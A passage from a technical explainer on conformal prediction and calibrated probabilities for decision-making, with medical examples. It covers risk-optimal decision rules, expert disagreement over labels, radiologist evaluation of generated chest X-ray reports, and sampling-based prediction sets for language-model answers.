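where the second term counts only if it is positive. To see why, imagine an opponent who may choose the probabilities but has to respect the coverage. The opponent puts 1 − α on the worst diagnosis in the set and α on the worst diagnosis outside it. If nothing outside is worse, all the probability goes on the worst diagnosis inside. The physician should choose the action for which this figure is lowest.

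Suppose she can send a patient home or order a test. Sending him home loses at most 5 if the right diagnosis is in the set, but up to 1,000 if it isn't. Testing loses at most 8 in the first case and 40 in the second. The max-min rule looks only inside the set and sends him home, since 5 is less than 8. At α = 5% the formula gives

- for sending him home, 5 + 0.05 × 995 = 54.75
- for testing, 8 + 0.05 × 32 = 9.6

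so she should test. Even at α = 1%, sending him home comes to 14.95 and testing to 8.32. The two rules agree only once α falls below about 0.3%, and with fewer than 333 calibration cases, split conformal prediction at that rate would simply list every diagnosis. A smaller α also tends to make the set longer. If the dangerous diagnosis joins the list, the max-min rule will recommend testing too.

Wang and Dobriban derive the formula for sets that reach their coverage for every individual patient, which no method can generally guarantee when patients' records are detailed. But they apply it to sets whose coverage holds only on average across patients, and rely on experiments to show that it helps. If the model's probabilities were right, the breathless patient's chance of a miss was 18%, so using α = 10% in the formula would understate the risk.

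A procedure called Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction builds the sets. It resembles Risk-Averse Calibration but accounts for losses outside the set when it chooses coverage for each case. The first test used the same X-ray task, with each utility turned into a loss by subtracting it from 10. The procedure made fewer critical mistakes there than Risk-Averse Calibration, but its average loss was slightly higher. A critical mistake is choosing the worst possible action for a patient who has one of the three conditions.

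They then multiplied the losses for severe mismatches by ten. The loss for leaving a COVID-19 patient without care rose to 100, while the loss for sending that patient for tests stayed at 2. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the loss from Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply as α grew. The new procedure's loss stayed stable, and it made almost no critical mistakes. For α of 5% or more, its decision rule also did better than the max-min rule when both used the same sets from older conformal methods.

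Much of this success is due to the loss table. Under the higher penalties, when a set contains only "normal", taking no action has a worst-case expected loss of 100 × α, while testing has a worst-case expected loss of 6. Once α passes 6%, the formula therefore selects testing even for this patient. It also selects testing for every other set, so the contents of the set no longer affect the decision. The formula correctly rules out doing nothing at such error rates, but a hospital could have tested everybody without building any sets.

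A second experiment used a simplified driving task. An object detector estimated whether something was close to a car in each of three directions (ahead, left and right), which gives eight possible states. At α = 3% and above, the new rule again had lower losses than the max-min rule on the same sets from older methods.

### The case for calibrated probabilities

The formula applies the largest loss to every diagnosis outside the set because the set provides no basis for using a smaller one. In the example, suppose the loss of 1,000 comes from a pulmonary embolism, which has a reliably estimated probability of 0.1%, and no other unlisted diagnosis has a loss above 5. Sending the patient home would then have an expected loss of at most about 6 instead of 54.75, so knowing that one probability could reverse the decision.

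Hullman and colleagues' main objection to prediction sets is that a set doesn't show which member is likelier, while calibrated probabilities let each user apply their own utilities. If an X-ray shows either a normal lung or COVID-19, taking no action gives the best average result when the chance of a normal lung is above 57% with the original utilities, or above 94% with the tenfold penalties. At 85%, two hospitals with different utilities could rightly make different choices from the same forecast. The set "normal, COVID-19" looks the same whether that chance is 45%, 85% or 97%, so the max-min rule orders tests each time.

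Users who want the best average result have to fill in the missing probabilities themselves. Hullman and colleagues imagine three possible answers, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set that contains only B and C. One reader might divide 95% between B and C in proportion to their priors, which gives about 63% and 32%. Another might give them 50% each. The coverage guarantee supports neither division, and the two readers may act differently. The objection is weaker for someone who cares most about the worst case, and Hullman and colleagues accept that this priority may be reasonable in diagnosis and treatment.

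The 60% figure makes the X-ray experiments look like stronger evidence against using probabilities than they are. The probability-based rule was designed to maximize average utility, and it did. Under the original table, maximizing average utility can mean doing nothing for a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19. If this seems unacceptable, the table's penalty for leaving COVID-19 untreated is too low, and raising it would also change what the probability-based rule recommends. With the tenfold penalties, that rule's average loss was still about as low as that of Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction.

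Defenders of sets can reply that calibrated probabilities are hard to get when there are many possible answers. Full calibration requires each answer to be right at its stated rate among all cases with the same forecast. If a developer rounds every probability to the nearest tenth and makes each forecast add up to one, there are 11 possible forecasts for two answers, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Checking each forecast separately soon takes more past cases than any hospital has. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the amount of data needed to calibrate an existing model without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Split conformal prediction, by contrast, needs only one threshold, however many answers there are.

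Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. Simeone points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it ignores the patient and always outputs how common each condition is. If 30% of a hospital's breathless patients have pneumonia, such a model would give each of them a 30% chance of having it. Like a prediction set that always lists every condition, this forecast doesn't help a doctor distinguish one patient from another.

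But a user doesn't need full calibration to act well on probabilities. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* studies a weaker condition called decision calibration. To check for it, the developer groups past cases by the action that looks best under the forecast, then tests whether the average forecast in each group matches how often each outcome occurred. With four actions there are only four groups, even with hundreds of possible diagnoses. The paper proves that if a user knows only that the forecasts pass this check, treating them as correct gives the highest average result the user can guarantee. One set of forecasts can serve several users if it passes the check for each.

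This addresses much of the reply about data, but the developer has to know every user's possible actions and losses in advance. The proof also assumes that the forecasts pass exactly, which a finite sample can't confirm. It further assumes that users care about average results, so it doesn't help a hospital that has promised to keep bad outcomes below a fixed rate.

Forecasts that pass only a still weaker check call for some caution, and the same paper measured how that caution affects utility. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict bicycle rentals and house prices, then compared trusting the forecasts with a more cautious rule. Under ordinary conditions, caution lowered average utility from 0.474 to 0.463 for bicycles and from 0.216 to 0.207 for houses, a loss of 2% to 4%. When the researchers changed the outcomes to hurt the trusting rule as much as the check allowed,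 the cautious rule did 5% to 7% better, with 0.412 against 0.393 for bicycles and 0.166 against 0.155 for houses.

Both approaches can mislead a physician who has information the model lacks. If she has noticed a swollen calf that isn't in the notes, a 28% chance of pulmonary embolism is probably too low for this patient, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on the notes. Hullman and colleagues stress that calibration covers only the information the model had. A prediction set has the same limit, and it doesn't include a probability that she could adjust.

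Calibrated probabilities are the better output when there are few possible answers, plenty of past cases and users who can state the loss from each error. This is often true for a lender deciding whether an applicant will repay. Prediction sets are better when there are too many possible answers to calibrate, or when the user has to limit how often a result falls below some standard. The max-min rule still requires a loss for every combination of action and listed answer, and the formula for expected loss also requires the worst loss outside the list. If a language model can name almost any disease, somebody has to decide how bad the worst unlisted disease could be.

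### Putting probabilities on the set

A developer can also show a probability for each member of the set. The set keeps its guarantee, and the user can choose among its members using the probabilities.

The guarantee holds even if the physician doesn't use the max-min rule. Each action has a worst result among the conditions in the set. As long as the action can't change the diagnosis, the actual result can be worse than that only if the set omits the true condition. She can therefore choose an action based on how probable each condition is and use the set to see what she is risking.

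Suppose the set is "normal, COVID-19", with probabilities of 85% and 12%, and the other two conditions share the remaining 3%. With the original utilities, the two main options look like this:

| Action | Expected utility | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| No action | about 8.5 | 0 |
| More tests | about 4.6 | 4 |

A physician who wants the best average result would take no action, while one who wants the highest floor would order tests. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the middle column is wrong too, but the guarantee on the floors still holds.

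The display can still confuse people because it shows two miss rates for the breathless patient, the procedure's average of 10% and the model's own estimate of 18%. The 18% is more relevant to calculating her expected loss if the model's probabilities have been accurate on similar past cases. Without that evidence, the physician has only the 10% average, which may be too low for this patient.

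## Defining an acceptable answer when several answers may be right

Calibrating prediction sets and checking their coverage both require a rule for which answers are acceptable. The rule was easy to set for the breathless patient, who had one right diagnosis. But two experts may disagree about whether a language model's treatment plan or summary of an annual report is good enough. The same prediction sets can have 95% coverage under a loose rule and 60% under a strict one.

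### Why there may be no single right answer

Sometimes one answer is right but nobody knows it yet. A scan can show whether a patient has a clot, and a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays. The rule for an acceptable answer is then easy to write, but the cases with known outcomes may be unusual. Doctors scan the patients they worry about most, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A calibration set of scanned patients or approved borrowers therefore isn't exchangeable with all patients or all applicants.

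The right answer can also depend on something the user left out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, give the example of a person who asks whether they can take ibuprofen for pain but doesn't mention their age, symptoms or medical history. A set of "yes" and "no" would contain the right answer but wouldn't help them decide. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to detect such questions from a model's internal activity, so that the model could ask for the missing details before answering. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four models.

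In other cases, several answers are right at once. If two antibiotics treat an infection equally well, either is an acceptable answer, but a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure needs both diagnoses. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) describes a similar need for complete answers in finance. Companies divide their business by product, region and type of customer, and a complete answer to a question about their segments has to name all of them.

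Experts may also disagree, and more evidence doesn't always settle the matter. Dermatologists looking at the same photograph often name different conditions. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) reports that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71 between different agencies' ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) compared four agencies and found no correlation above 0.504 and some negative ones. A model's prediction of a company's ESG rating can therefore match one agency's rating but not another's.

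Finally, the reference answer, which developers treat as correct, may be wrong or incomplete. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, asked radiologists to check 97 original chest X-ray reports against the images, and 30 reports failed. Spörer's collection of 2,967 questions about annual reports needed 67 corrections for incomplete reference answers and 15 for claims that the source didn't support. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, rechecked four sets of financial calculation questions, corrected between 6.6% and 12.8% of the answers in each, and reworded ambiguous questions. On the set that needed the most changes, DeepSeek-R1's measured accuracy rose from 71% to 83.5%, even though the new marking was stricter.

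Wrong reference answers can raise or lower true coverage. If 7% of them are wrong and the lists contain the reference answer in 90% of cases, the lists might contain the correct answer in as few as 83%. With a good model, true coverage is more likely to rise. Suppose that 7 of 99 calibration cases have wrong reference answers and that the model gives those answers very low probabilities. Those cases then have the seven largest scores, so the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of all 99 scores, is also the 90th smallest of the 92 scores from cases with correct reference answers. True coverage rises to 90/93, or about 97%, and the errors in the hospital's records make its lists longer than 90% coverage requires.

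### At least one acceptable answer, all of them, or no dangerous one

For open-ended questions, developers usually promise that the set contains at least one acceptable answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) states the guarantee this way for a method that samples several responses from a language model and groups those with the same meaning. It also notes that sampling may produce no acceptable response to some questions, in which case no set chosen from the samples can contain one.

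A guarantee that the set will contain at least one acceptable answer doesn't prevent it from also containing a harmful one. Suppose a patient with a bladder infection has a severe penicillin allergy, and the model lists two antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and amoxicillin. The set counts as correct because nitrofurantoin is a standard treatment, but amoxicillin is a penicillin and could kill this patient. If the model produced the same list for 1,000 such patients, its coverage would be 100%. Lengthening the list never lowers coverage, but it gives a dangerous treatment more chances to appear.

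A wrong diagnosis on a list usually leads only to an extra test, but a wrong treatment can do harm as soon as someone gives it. The max-min rule doesn't prevent this harm, because it compares actions across a list of possible conditions, and here the list is of treatments, which are actions.

A developer can instead promise that the set contains every acceptable answer. This takes a small change to the calibration step. Suppose a past patient had both pneumonia and heart failure, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15, which makes their scores 0.45 and 0.85. The developer records the smaller score for this patient to promise at least one right answer, or the larger score to promise both. Recording the larger score raises the threshold and makes the sets longer, but the rest of the procedure stays the same. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) adapts its method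 this way and shows that its guarantees still hold.

Medical advice often needs a guarantee that every necessary action is included. A management plan may require a blood test, a change of medicine and a follow-up visit, so guaranteeing at least one appropriate action would be nearly useless. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

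The third promise is that the set contains no dangerous answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that comes close to this. It limits the number of incorrect candidates to a tolerance the user chooses, then tries to include as many correct ones as it can. The method counts harmless and fatal mistakes equally, but a developer with suitable labels could count only the dangerous candidates.

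| Promise | Useless way to keep it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| At least one acceptable answer | List everything | The user needs one answer and can recognize a good one |
| Every acceptable answer | List everything | The user wants to rule out whatever isn't listed |
| No dangerous answer | List nothing | The user may follow any listed answer without checking it |

A limit on how often sets contain a dangerous answer needs to be paired with a coverage target, because empty sets would always meet the limit. If at most 10% of sets lack an acceptable answer and at most 5% contain a dangerous one, then at least 85% contain an acceptable answer and no dangerous one. But if the model often ranks amoxicillin above nitrofurantoin for patients allergic to penicillin, it may be impossible to meet both limits with a single cut-off on its scores, because any cut-off low enough to include nitrofurantoin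 in those cases would also include amoxicillin.

### When the experts disagree

Developers usually settle disagreement by majority vote and calibrate on the winning label. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* how much of the disagreement this can hide, using 1,949 skin cases and a classifier that chose among 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had examined each case and ranked the conditions they considered plausible.

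Each condition gets a weight of 1 when a dermatologist ranks it first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on, with ties sharing the weight. If one dermatologist ranks an age wart first and a mole second, and another ranks a mole first and melanoma second, the mole gets a weight of 1.5, the age wart 1 and melanoma 0.5, or 50%, 33% and 17% of the total. "Mole" is the winning label, so a set containing only "mole" would count as a complete success, even though the mole has only half of the total weight.

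Stutz and colleagues calibrated prediction sets to include the experts' winning label 73% of the time, a target chosen to match the accuracy of the classifier's top three answers. On average, the sets contained only 62% of the experts' weighted opinion. One set left out melanoma, although the experts had listed it.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random in proportion to the experts' weights. In the example, about half of the draws would be "mole" and a sixth would be "melanoma". The researchers drew ten labels for each calibration case and used them all to set the threshold. Average coverage of expert opinion rose to the 73% target, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

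The usual proof of coverage fails when ten labels are drawn for one patient, because they are not equivalent to labels from ten patients. With repeated draws, Stutz and colleagues could guarantee only 1 − 2α, which is 46% at this target, although actual coverage stayed close to 73%. Drawing a single label per case restores the full guarantee, but coverage then varies more with which labels are drawn. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also restores the full guarantee, using a different statistical measure of evidence. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) restores it by keeping every candidate that would pass under at least one of the draws, so its sets are never shorter than those from averaging.

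The larger sets cover dermatologists' opinions about what a patient has, and those opinions may be wrong. If a biopsy could settle the question, its result would make a better label than any weighting of opinions. Stutz and colleagues accept this limit, and argue that expert opinion is the best available standard when nobody observes the truth. The sets' coverage is also an average over opinions, so it can reach 73% even if the sets regularly leave out a condition that only a minority of experts suspect. The same problem arises when several labels are true. In a test on pictures of up to two digits, the method reached its 90% target on average, but one of its sets contained only one of the two digits in the picture.

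In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) used Monte Carlo conformal prediction with language models that tutor students and review scientific papers. Reviewers often give the same paper different scores, and each score may be defensible. Text chosen by the max-min rule was sometimes so generic that quality fell. Daheim and Gurevych urge developers to collect several labels for each case instead of one.

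Prediction sets can also reach their coverage target for the majority label without reflecting the range of expert opinion. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested this on images of cervical cells from women in rural Kenya. Four experts sorted 438 test images into normal cells, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefacts (flaws in the image or sample). Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

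The researchers combined three image classifiers with three conformal methods. At α = 5%, the sets contained the majority label for 89% to 98% of images, depending on the combination. But across all the error rates they tried, the categories in a set exactly matched those the experts had chosen for only about 33% of images. The combination that reached 98% listed 2.21 of the four categories on average. On average, 69% of the categories in one of its sets had been chosen by at least one expert, and the sets contained 78% of the categories the experts chose.

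An exact match is a strict test, because the methods are designed only to include one label and the researchers had calibrated them on majority votes. Four experts are also a small sample, and a fifth might have chosen one of the seemingly extra categories. But the study excluded images on which no two experts agreed, so it left out some of the hardest cases. A physician who sees "low-grade or high-grade" still shouldn't assume that some expert would defend each option.

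### Chest X-ray reports judged by radiologists

Choosing a rule is harder for free text, because no two reports are identical and each contains many statements. Kontogeorgis and colleagues used MedGemma, a Google model that reads medical images and text, to write ten reports for each of 97 chest X-ray examinations. Two radiologists compared all 970 reports with the images, using criteria called CLARITY. For each of 12 categories, such as pneumonia, collapsed lung and bones, they recorded whether it was relevant for the patient and whether the report addressed it correctly, incorrectly or not at all. A report was acceptable if it was correct in every relevant category, and only 39.4% of the reports met this standard.

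Earlier studies of prediction sets used automatic scores to save radiologists' time. One such score uses CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from a report's text, to compare the findings in the model's report with those in the radiologist's original. The score penalizes a report for correctly mentioning something the radiologist missed. It also counts a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each.

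Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared 14 automatic scores with the radiologists' judgments. The CheXbert score had a correlation of −0.126 with those judgments (95% confidence interval −0.339 to 0.093), so there was no sign that reports with higher scores were better. The best score, GREEN, reached 0.70, probably because it measures clinically significant errors and discounts minor ones. This figure overstates how well GREEN would work for prediction sets, because calibration requires a verdict on each report and the researchers averaged over the ten reports for each examination before calculating the correlations.

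They then built prediction sets with two methods that choose among a model's sampled answers, SCOPE-Gen and Conformal Language Modeling (CLM), each with two ways of scoring a set. In one test they calibrated on 196 other examinations, counting a report as acceptable if its CheXbert score was at least 0.4, and checked the sets against the radiologists' verdicts. In another they calibrated on the radiologists' verdicts directly, repeating the process over 100 random splits of the 97 examinations. The table gives coverage by the radiologists' standard and the average number of reports in a set:

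| Error rate and method | Calibrated with CheXbert | Calibrated with radiologists | Usable runs with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, SCOPE-Gen (count) | 67%, 5.00 reports | 73%, 8.63 reports | 100 of 100 |
| 30%, SCOPE-Gen (max) | 68%, 4.70 | 62%, 5.50 | 31 |
| 30%, CLM (count) | 75%, 9.59 | 64%, 8.91 | 6 |
| 30%, CLM (max) | 76%, 9.91 | 65%, 8.02 | 3 |
| 45%, SCOPE-Gen (count) | 53%, 2.00 | 60%, 3.05 | 100 |
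| 45%, SCOPE-Gen (max) | 54%, 2.23 | 56%, 3.07 | 100 |
| 45%, CLM (count) | 77%, 10.00 | 72%, 7.84 | 48 |
| 45%, CLM (max) | 67%, 8.05 | 70%, 7.80 | 55 |

In the remaining runs, calibration failed to produce a usable set. The averages for radiologist calibration exclude those failures, so the rows with three or six usable runs provide very little evidence about the methods.

At α = 45%, one version of CLM always returned all ten reports, so its coverage of 77% is the most that any method of choosing among them could achieve. For the other 23% of examinations, MedGemma hadn't written a single acceptable report. If each report had an independent 39.4% chance of passing, at least one of the ten would pass more than 99% of the time, so the model evidently fails repeatedly on the same images. A coverage target of 90% was therefore out of reach, and even 70% left little room for error.

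Guaranteeing only that a set contains at least one acceptable answer is also a weak promise for the longest sets. A radiologist who received all ten reports would find about six of them unacceptable on average. Short sets look better, since SCOPE-Gen's sets of two contained an acceptable report for 53% of examinations, compared with 39.4% for a single report picked at random, but that is still a poor result for medical use.

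SCOPE-Gen came within three points of its targets even though it was calibrated on a score unrelated to the radiologists' verdicts. An unrelated score can give roughly the right coverage if it happens to produce sets of about the right size. When the researchers raised the required CheXbert score from 0.4 to 0.6, one version's sets at α = 45% grew from two reports to six, and its coverage rose from 53% to 70%, against an unchanged target of 55%. At α = 30%, no method produced a usable set under the stricter requirement.

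These figures come from one model and one public dataset. The 97 examinations were the ones the radiologists finished in time, not a random sample. Other models may write far better reports. The finding about CheXbert is more robust, because CheXbert's flaws would remain even if a better model wrote the reports.

### Writing a rule and testing it

A developer can define an acceptable answer in four steps before calibrating anything:

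1. Write the rule so that two people would apply it in the same way. Spörer's earlier question about "key financial figures" caused trouble because companies disagree about which figures are key, so he replaced it with a list of named measures. An acceptable answer had to give at least 60% of the measures in the reference answer and every headline figure, such as revenue and net income. The rule also allowed for rounding and differences in units.
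2. Weight errors by their consequences. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a doctor should take the action, and 3 or less that she shouldn't. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe harm from doing the action or omitting it. The physicians could also mark two actions as equivalent, so that a plan with one good antibiotic didn't lose marks for leaving out another.
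3. Have several experts label a random sample of the cases the model will meet. They should judge each answer against the evidence, such as the X-ray itself, and the developer should keep every expert's label. Wu and colleagues used three physicians per action and called an error severe only if all three did. A more cautious hospital could count an error as severe if any one of them did.
4. Test any automatic judge against those labels before using it for calibration.

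Wu and colleagues used language models for the last step, matching free-text plans to the physicians' ratings, and checked the results against 1,410 labels from three physicians. Agreement between the program and the physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians. But the program only had to recognize actions that physicians had already rated, and models that score answers without such a list may do much worse. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which language models barely agreed on absolute scores, with a coefficient of about 0.04.

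Overall agreement can also look good because most cases are easy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that they disagreed mostly about texts that also divided the humans. A developer should therefore report the judge's results for disputed cases separately, where a coverage figure is least certain.

Accepting a bad answer is a more dangerous mistake for the judge than rejecting a good one, because it makes the sets miss more often than the developer promised, while rejecting good answers makes them longer than necessary. The danger grows with the length of the set. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of unacceptable answers, independently of one another, a set of ten unacceptable answers has a 40% chance of counting as a hit. To be 95% confident that the judge's false acceptance rate is below 5%, the developer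 would need to test it on at least 59 unacceptable answers and see it accept none.

If the judge fails, the developer can calibrate on the experts' labels alone. With 300 cases at α = 10%, long-run coverage would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, which may be good enough. But labeling takes up the experts' time. In the chest X-ray study, 970 reports on only 97 examinations each received two labels in each of 12 categories, for a total of 23,280 labels.

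## Building a prediction set from a language model's outputs

Split conformal prediction needs a fixed list of options and a score for each. A multiple-choice question comes with the list, and the model's probabilities can serve as the scores. For a free-text question, the developer must first have the model generate candidate answers, and the lowest error rate the developer can guarantee then depends on those answers.

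### Multiple-choice questions

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a score for every possible next token. If the prompt ends with "The correct answer is option", a developer can take the scores for A, B, C and D and rescale them into probabilities that add up to one. The rest of the procedure is the same as for the four diagnoses in the emergency department.

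Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tried this with LLaMA-13B, a model far weaker than today's. They used exam questions in 16 subjects, including clinical knowledge, professional medicine and professional accounting. The model's probabilities depend on how the prompt is worded, so they asked each question using ten different prompts and averaged the results. In each subject they calibrated on a random half of the questions, tested on the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

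At α = 10%, the sets met the 90% target in every subject. They were longest in hard subjects such as formal logic and college chemistry. In most subjects, single-option sets were right close to 90% of the time, well above the accuracy of the model's top choice over all questions. A short set was therefore a useful sign that the answer could be trusted. But some subjects had only about 50 calibration questions, so coverage after a single calibration could easily be several points off target. Averaging over 100 repetitions hides this variation.

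Coverage also fell when the calibration questions came from a different subject. A threshold set on high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. The shortfall was smaller between related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. A hospital that sets its threshold on exam questions therefore shouldn't expect the same coverage on patients' notes.

*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) adds a second round of questioning. If the set for a question is C and D, the developer removes A and B and asks the model again. The model then has fewer wrong options to choose from, but it can't recover a right answer that the first round removed. If the sets leave out the right answer 10% of the time, the second answer can be right at most 90% of the time.

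Exam questions also always include the right answer among the options, which isn't guaranteed in medicine. If a physician gives the model four diagnoses and the patient has a collapsed lung, which isn't one of them, no set drawn from those four can contain the right diagnosis. Letting the model write its own candidates avoids this restriction.

### Sampling candidates for free text

Nobody can score every possible free-text answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. The practical alternative is to ask the model the same question several times. The answers can differ because models usually pick each token partly at random.

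Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, built a method with a coverage guarantee on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject the answer if its quality score is too low. The researchers used the probability that the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
3. Reject it if its wording overlaps too much with an answer already in the set.
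4. Otherwise add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set, such as the quality of its best answer or the sum of all the qualities.
5. Stop if that score reaches a threshold or if the number of samples reaches a maximum, which was 20 in their experiments. If not, go back to the first step.

The simplest confidence score is the number of samples. If every sample had the same independent chance p of being acceptable, the number needed for an error rate of α would be

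log α / log(1 − p), rounded up.

In the chest X-ray reports that Kontogeorgis and colleagues studied, p was 39.4%, so the formula gives five samples at α = 10%. Even ten samples weren't enough, because the model repeated its mistakes. The developer therefore has to use real cases to determine when to stop sampling.

The method has three thresholds, for quality, overlap and confidence, so the developer can't set them by sorting one list of scores and taking the score at a given rank. Quach and colleagues try many combinations of thresholds on the calibration set. For each combination, they count the misses, which are cases whose set has no acceptable answer, and calculate the probability of that few misses or fewer if the true miss rate were α. A combination passes if this probability is at most 5%. With 100 cases and α = 10%, a passing combination can have at most four misses, while split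 conformal prediction would allow nine.

This strictness gives a stronger guarantee. With 95% probability, the calibration set gives long-run coverage of at least 90%, so a hospital that calibrates only once has some protection against an unlucky calibration set. Trying many combinations raises the risk that one passes by luck, so the method uses part of the data to rank the combinations and tests them in order on the rest, stopping at the first failure. Of those that pass, it keeps the one with the best balance of short sets and few wasted samples. If none passes, it returns no sets.

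Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average miss rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, confidence scores based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those from counting samples. On longer texts, counting gave sets of comparable size but wasted more samples than scoring a set by its best answer. The models were small and old, and the researchers used automatic comparisons with reference texts to determine which answers were acceptable.

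Since only one report in a set has to be acceptable, the same paper calibrates another threshold to select individual sentences. This threshold limits how often the selection contains any wrong sentence, so a radiologist could rely on some findings even in a report that is unacceptable as a whole.

### Reducing the number of expert judgments

Conformal Language Modeling requires a verdict on every sample in the calibration set. For 600 cases with 20 samples each, that means 12,000 verdicts, which is a lot of work if radiologists have to give them.

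Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) proposed a more efficient method, SCOPE-Gen, in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*. It generates candidate answers, then removes near-duplicates, then removes low-quality answers. Each step has its own threshold and its own share of the calibration cases, so the ordinary conformal procedure works for each. The final set contains an acceptable answer if the first step produces at least one and at least one remains after both filters. The steps' success probabilities multiply, so if each step succeeds 96.6% of the time when the steps before it have succeeded, overall coverage is 0.966³, or about 90%.

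To calibrate a step, the developer only needs to know the position of the first acceptable answer in the list, so the expert can stop checking there. On chest X-ray reports at α = 30%, SCOPE-Gen needed an average of 4.2 verdicts per case instead of 20, or about 2,500 for 600 cases. Its sets averaged 7.4 reports, compared with 14.4 for Conformal Language Modeling. An automatic score gave the verdicts in this experiment, so the saving in experts' time is a projection.

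SCOPE-Gen gives only the ordinary guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. It also failed to calibrate in about 20% of attempts on the X-ray reports, because too many cases had no acceptable report among the 20 samples. Conformal Language Modeling failed in 24% of attempts, and in 82% when the researchers cut its maximum to ten samples.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, sample several responses and return either one of them or "I don't know". A second language model rates each claim in a response, and the response's score is the product of those ratings, so three claims rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.65. The procedure discards responses that score below a calibrated threshold, then draws at random from the remaining responses and "I don't know". In the experiments, "I don't know" had a weight of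 10%, and 20 responses shared the other 90% equally before any were discarded. The chance of returning "I don't know" is therefore 31% if five responses pass the threshold and 69% if only one does.

The calibration limits how often the output contains a false claim. The researchers compared the new method with an older one that deletes doubtful claims from a finished response. On mathematics problems, where deleting one step can ruin a solution, the new method gave complete solutions more often than the older one when the target was strict. On biographies, a language model used as a judge rated the older method's heavily edited texts higher when refusals were included in the average. Neither method gives a physician alternatives to compare, so both suit users who want one text they can rely on.

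### Error rates that no selection rule can reach

All of these methods choose among answers the model wrote, so they always miss when none of those answers is acceptable, the same limit that appeared in the chest X-ray study.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, turn this into a number that a developer can calculate before promising anything. The developer draws K answers to each of n calibration questions and counts the questions for which all K fail. The minimum achievable risk level is

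number of questions with no acceptable sample / (n + 1).

Their procedure then gives each sampled answer a confidence score, based partly on how well it agrees with the other samples, and lowers the cut-off until the calibration set satisfies

(number of questions missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the new question as a miss, since nobody knows yet whether it will be one.

Suppose a hospital draws 20 answers to each of 100 calibration questions, and all 20 are wrong for eight of them. Returning every sample would still miss those eight questions. The minimum risk level is 8/101, or 7.9%, so the hospital can't promise an error rate of 5%. That would require no more than four misses, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%.

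It can't guarantee 8% either. Li and colleagues state their guarantee for any α at or above the minimum risk level, but with eight misses the left side of the inequality is 9/101, or 8.9%, so no cut-off satisfies it for an α between 7.9% and 8.9%. The gap is always equivalent to one case, so it hardly matters with 1,000 questions, but a hospital with 100 should use the higher figure.

More calibration questions would measure the limit more precisely but wouldn't change the model's true failure rate. Eight failures in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so testing more questions could show that 5% is reachable, or that even 10% isn't. To lower the true rate, the hospital needs a better model, a looser rule for acceptable answers or more sampled answers per question. Li and colleagues found that each additional sampled answer helped less than the one before.

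If a developer left the eight failed questions out of the calibration set, the procedure would run at α = 5%, but the 95% coverage would apply only to questions that the model can answer acceptably within 20 tries. Over all questions, coverage would be about 0.95 × 0.92, or 87%, and nobody can tell in advance which new questions belong to the other 8%. According to Li and colleagues, several earlier methods assumed that every question would have an acceptable sample.

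They tested their procedure with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets of 4,000 questions each, including two from medicine and one from finance. They drew 20 samples per question and randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. Coverage met or exceeded the target on all six datasets when α was at or above the minimum risk level, but usually fell short when α was below it. Merging answers with nearly the same meaning made the prediction sets smaller.

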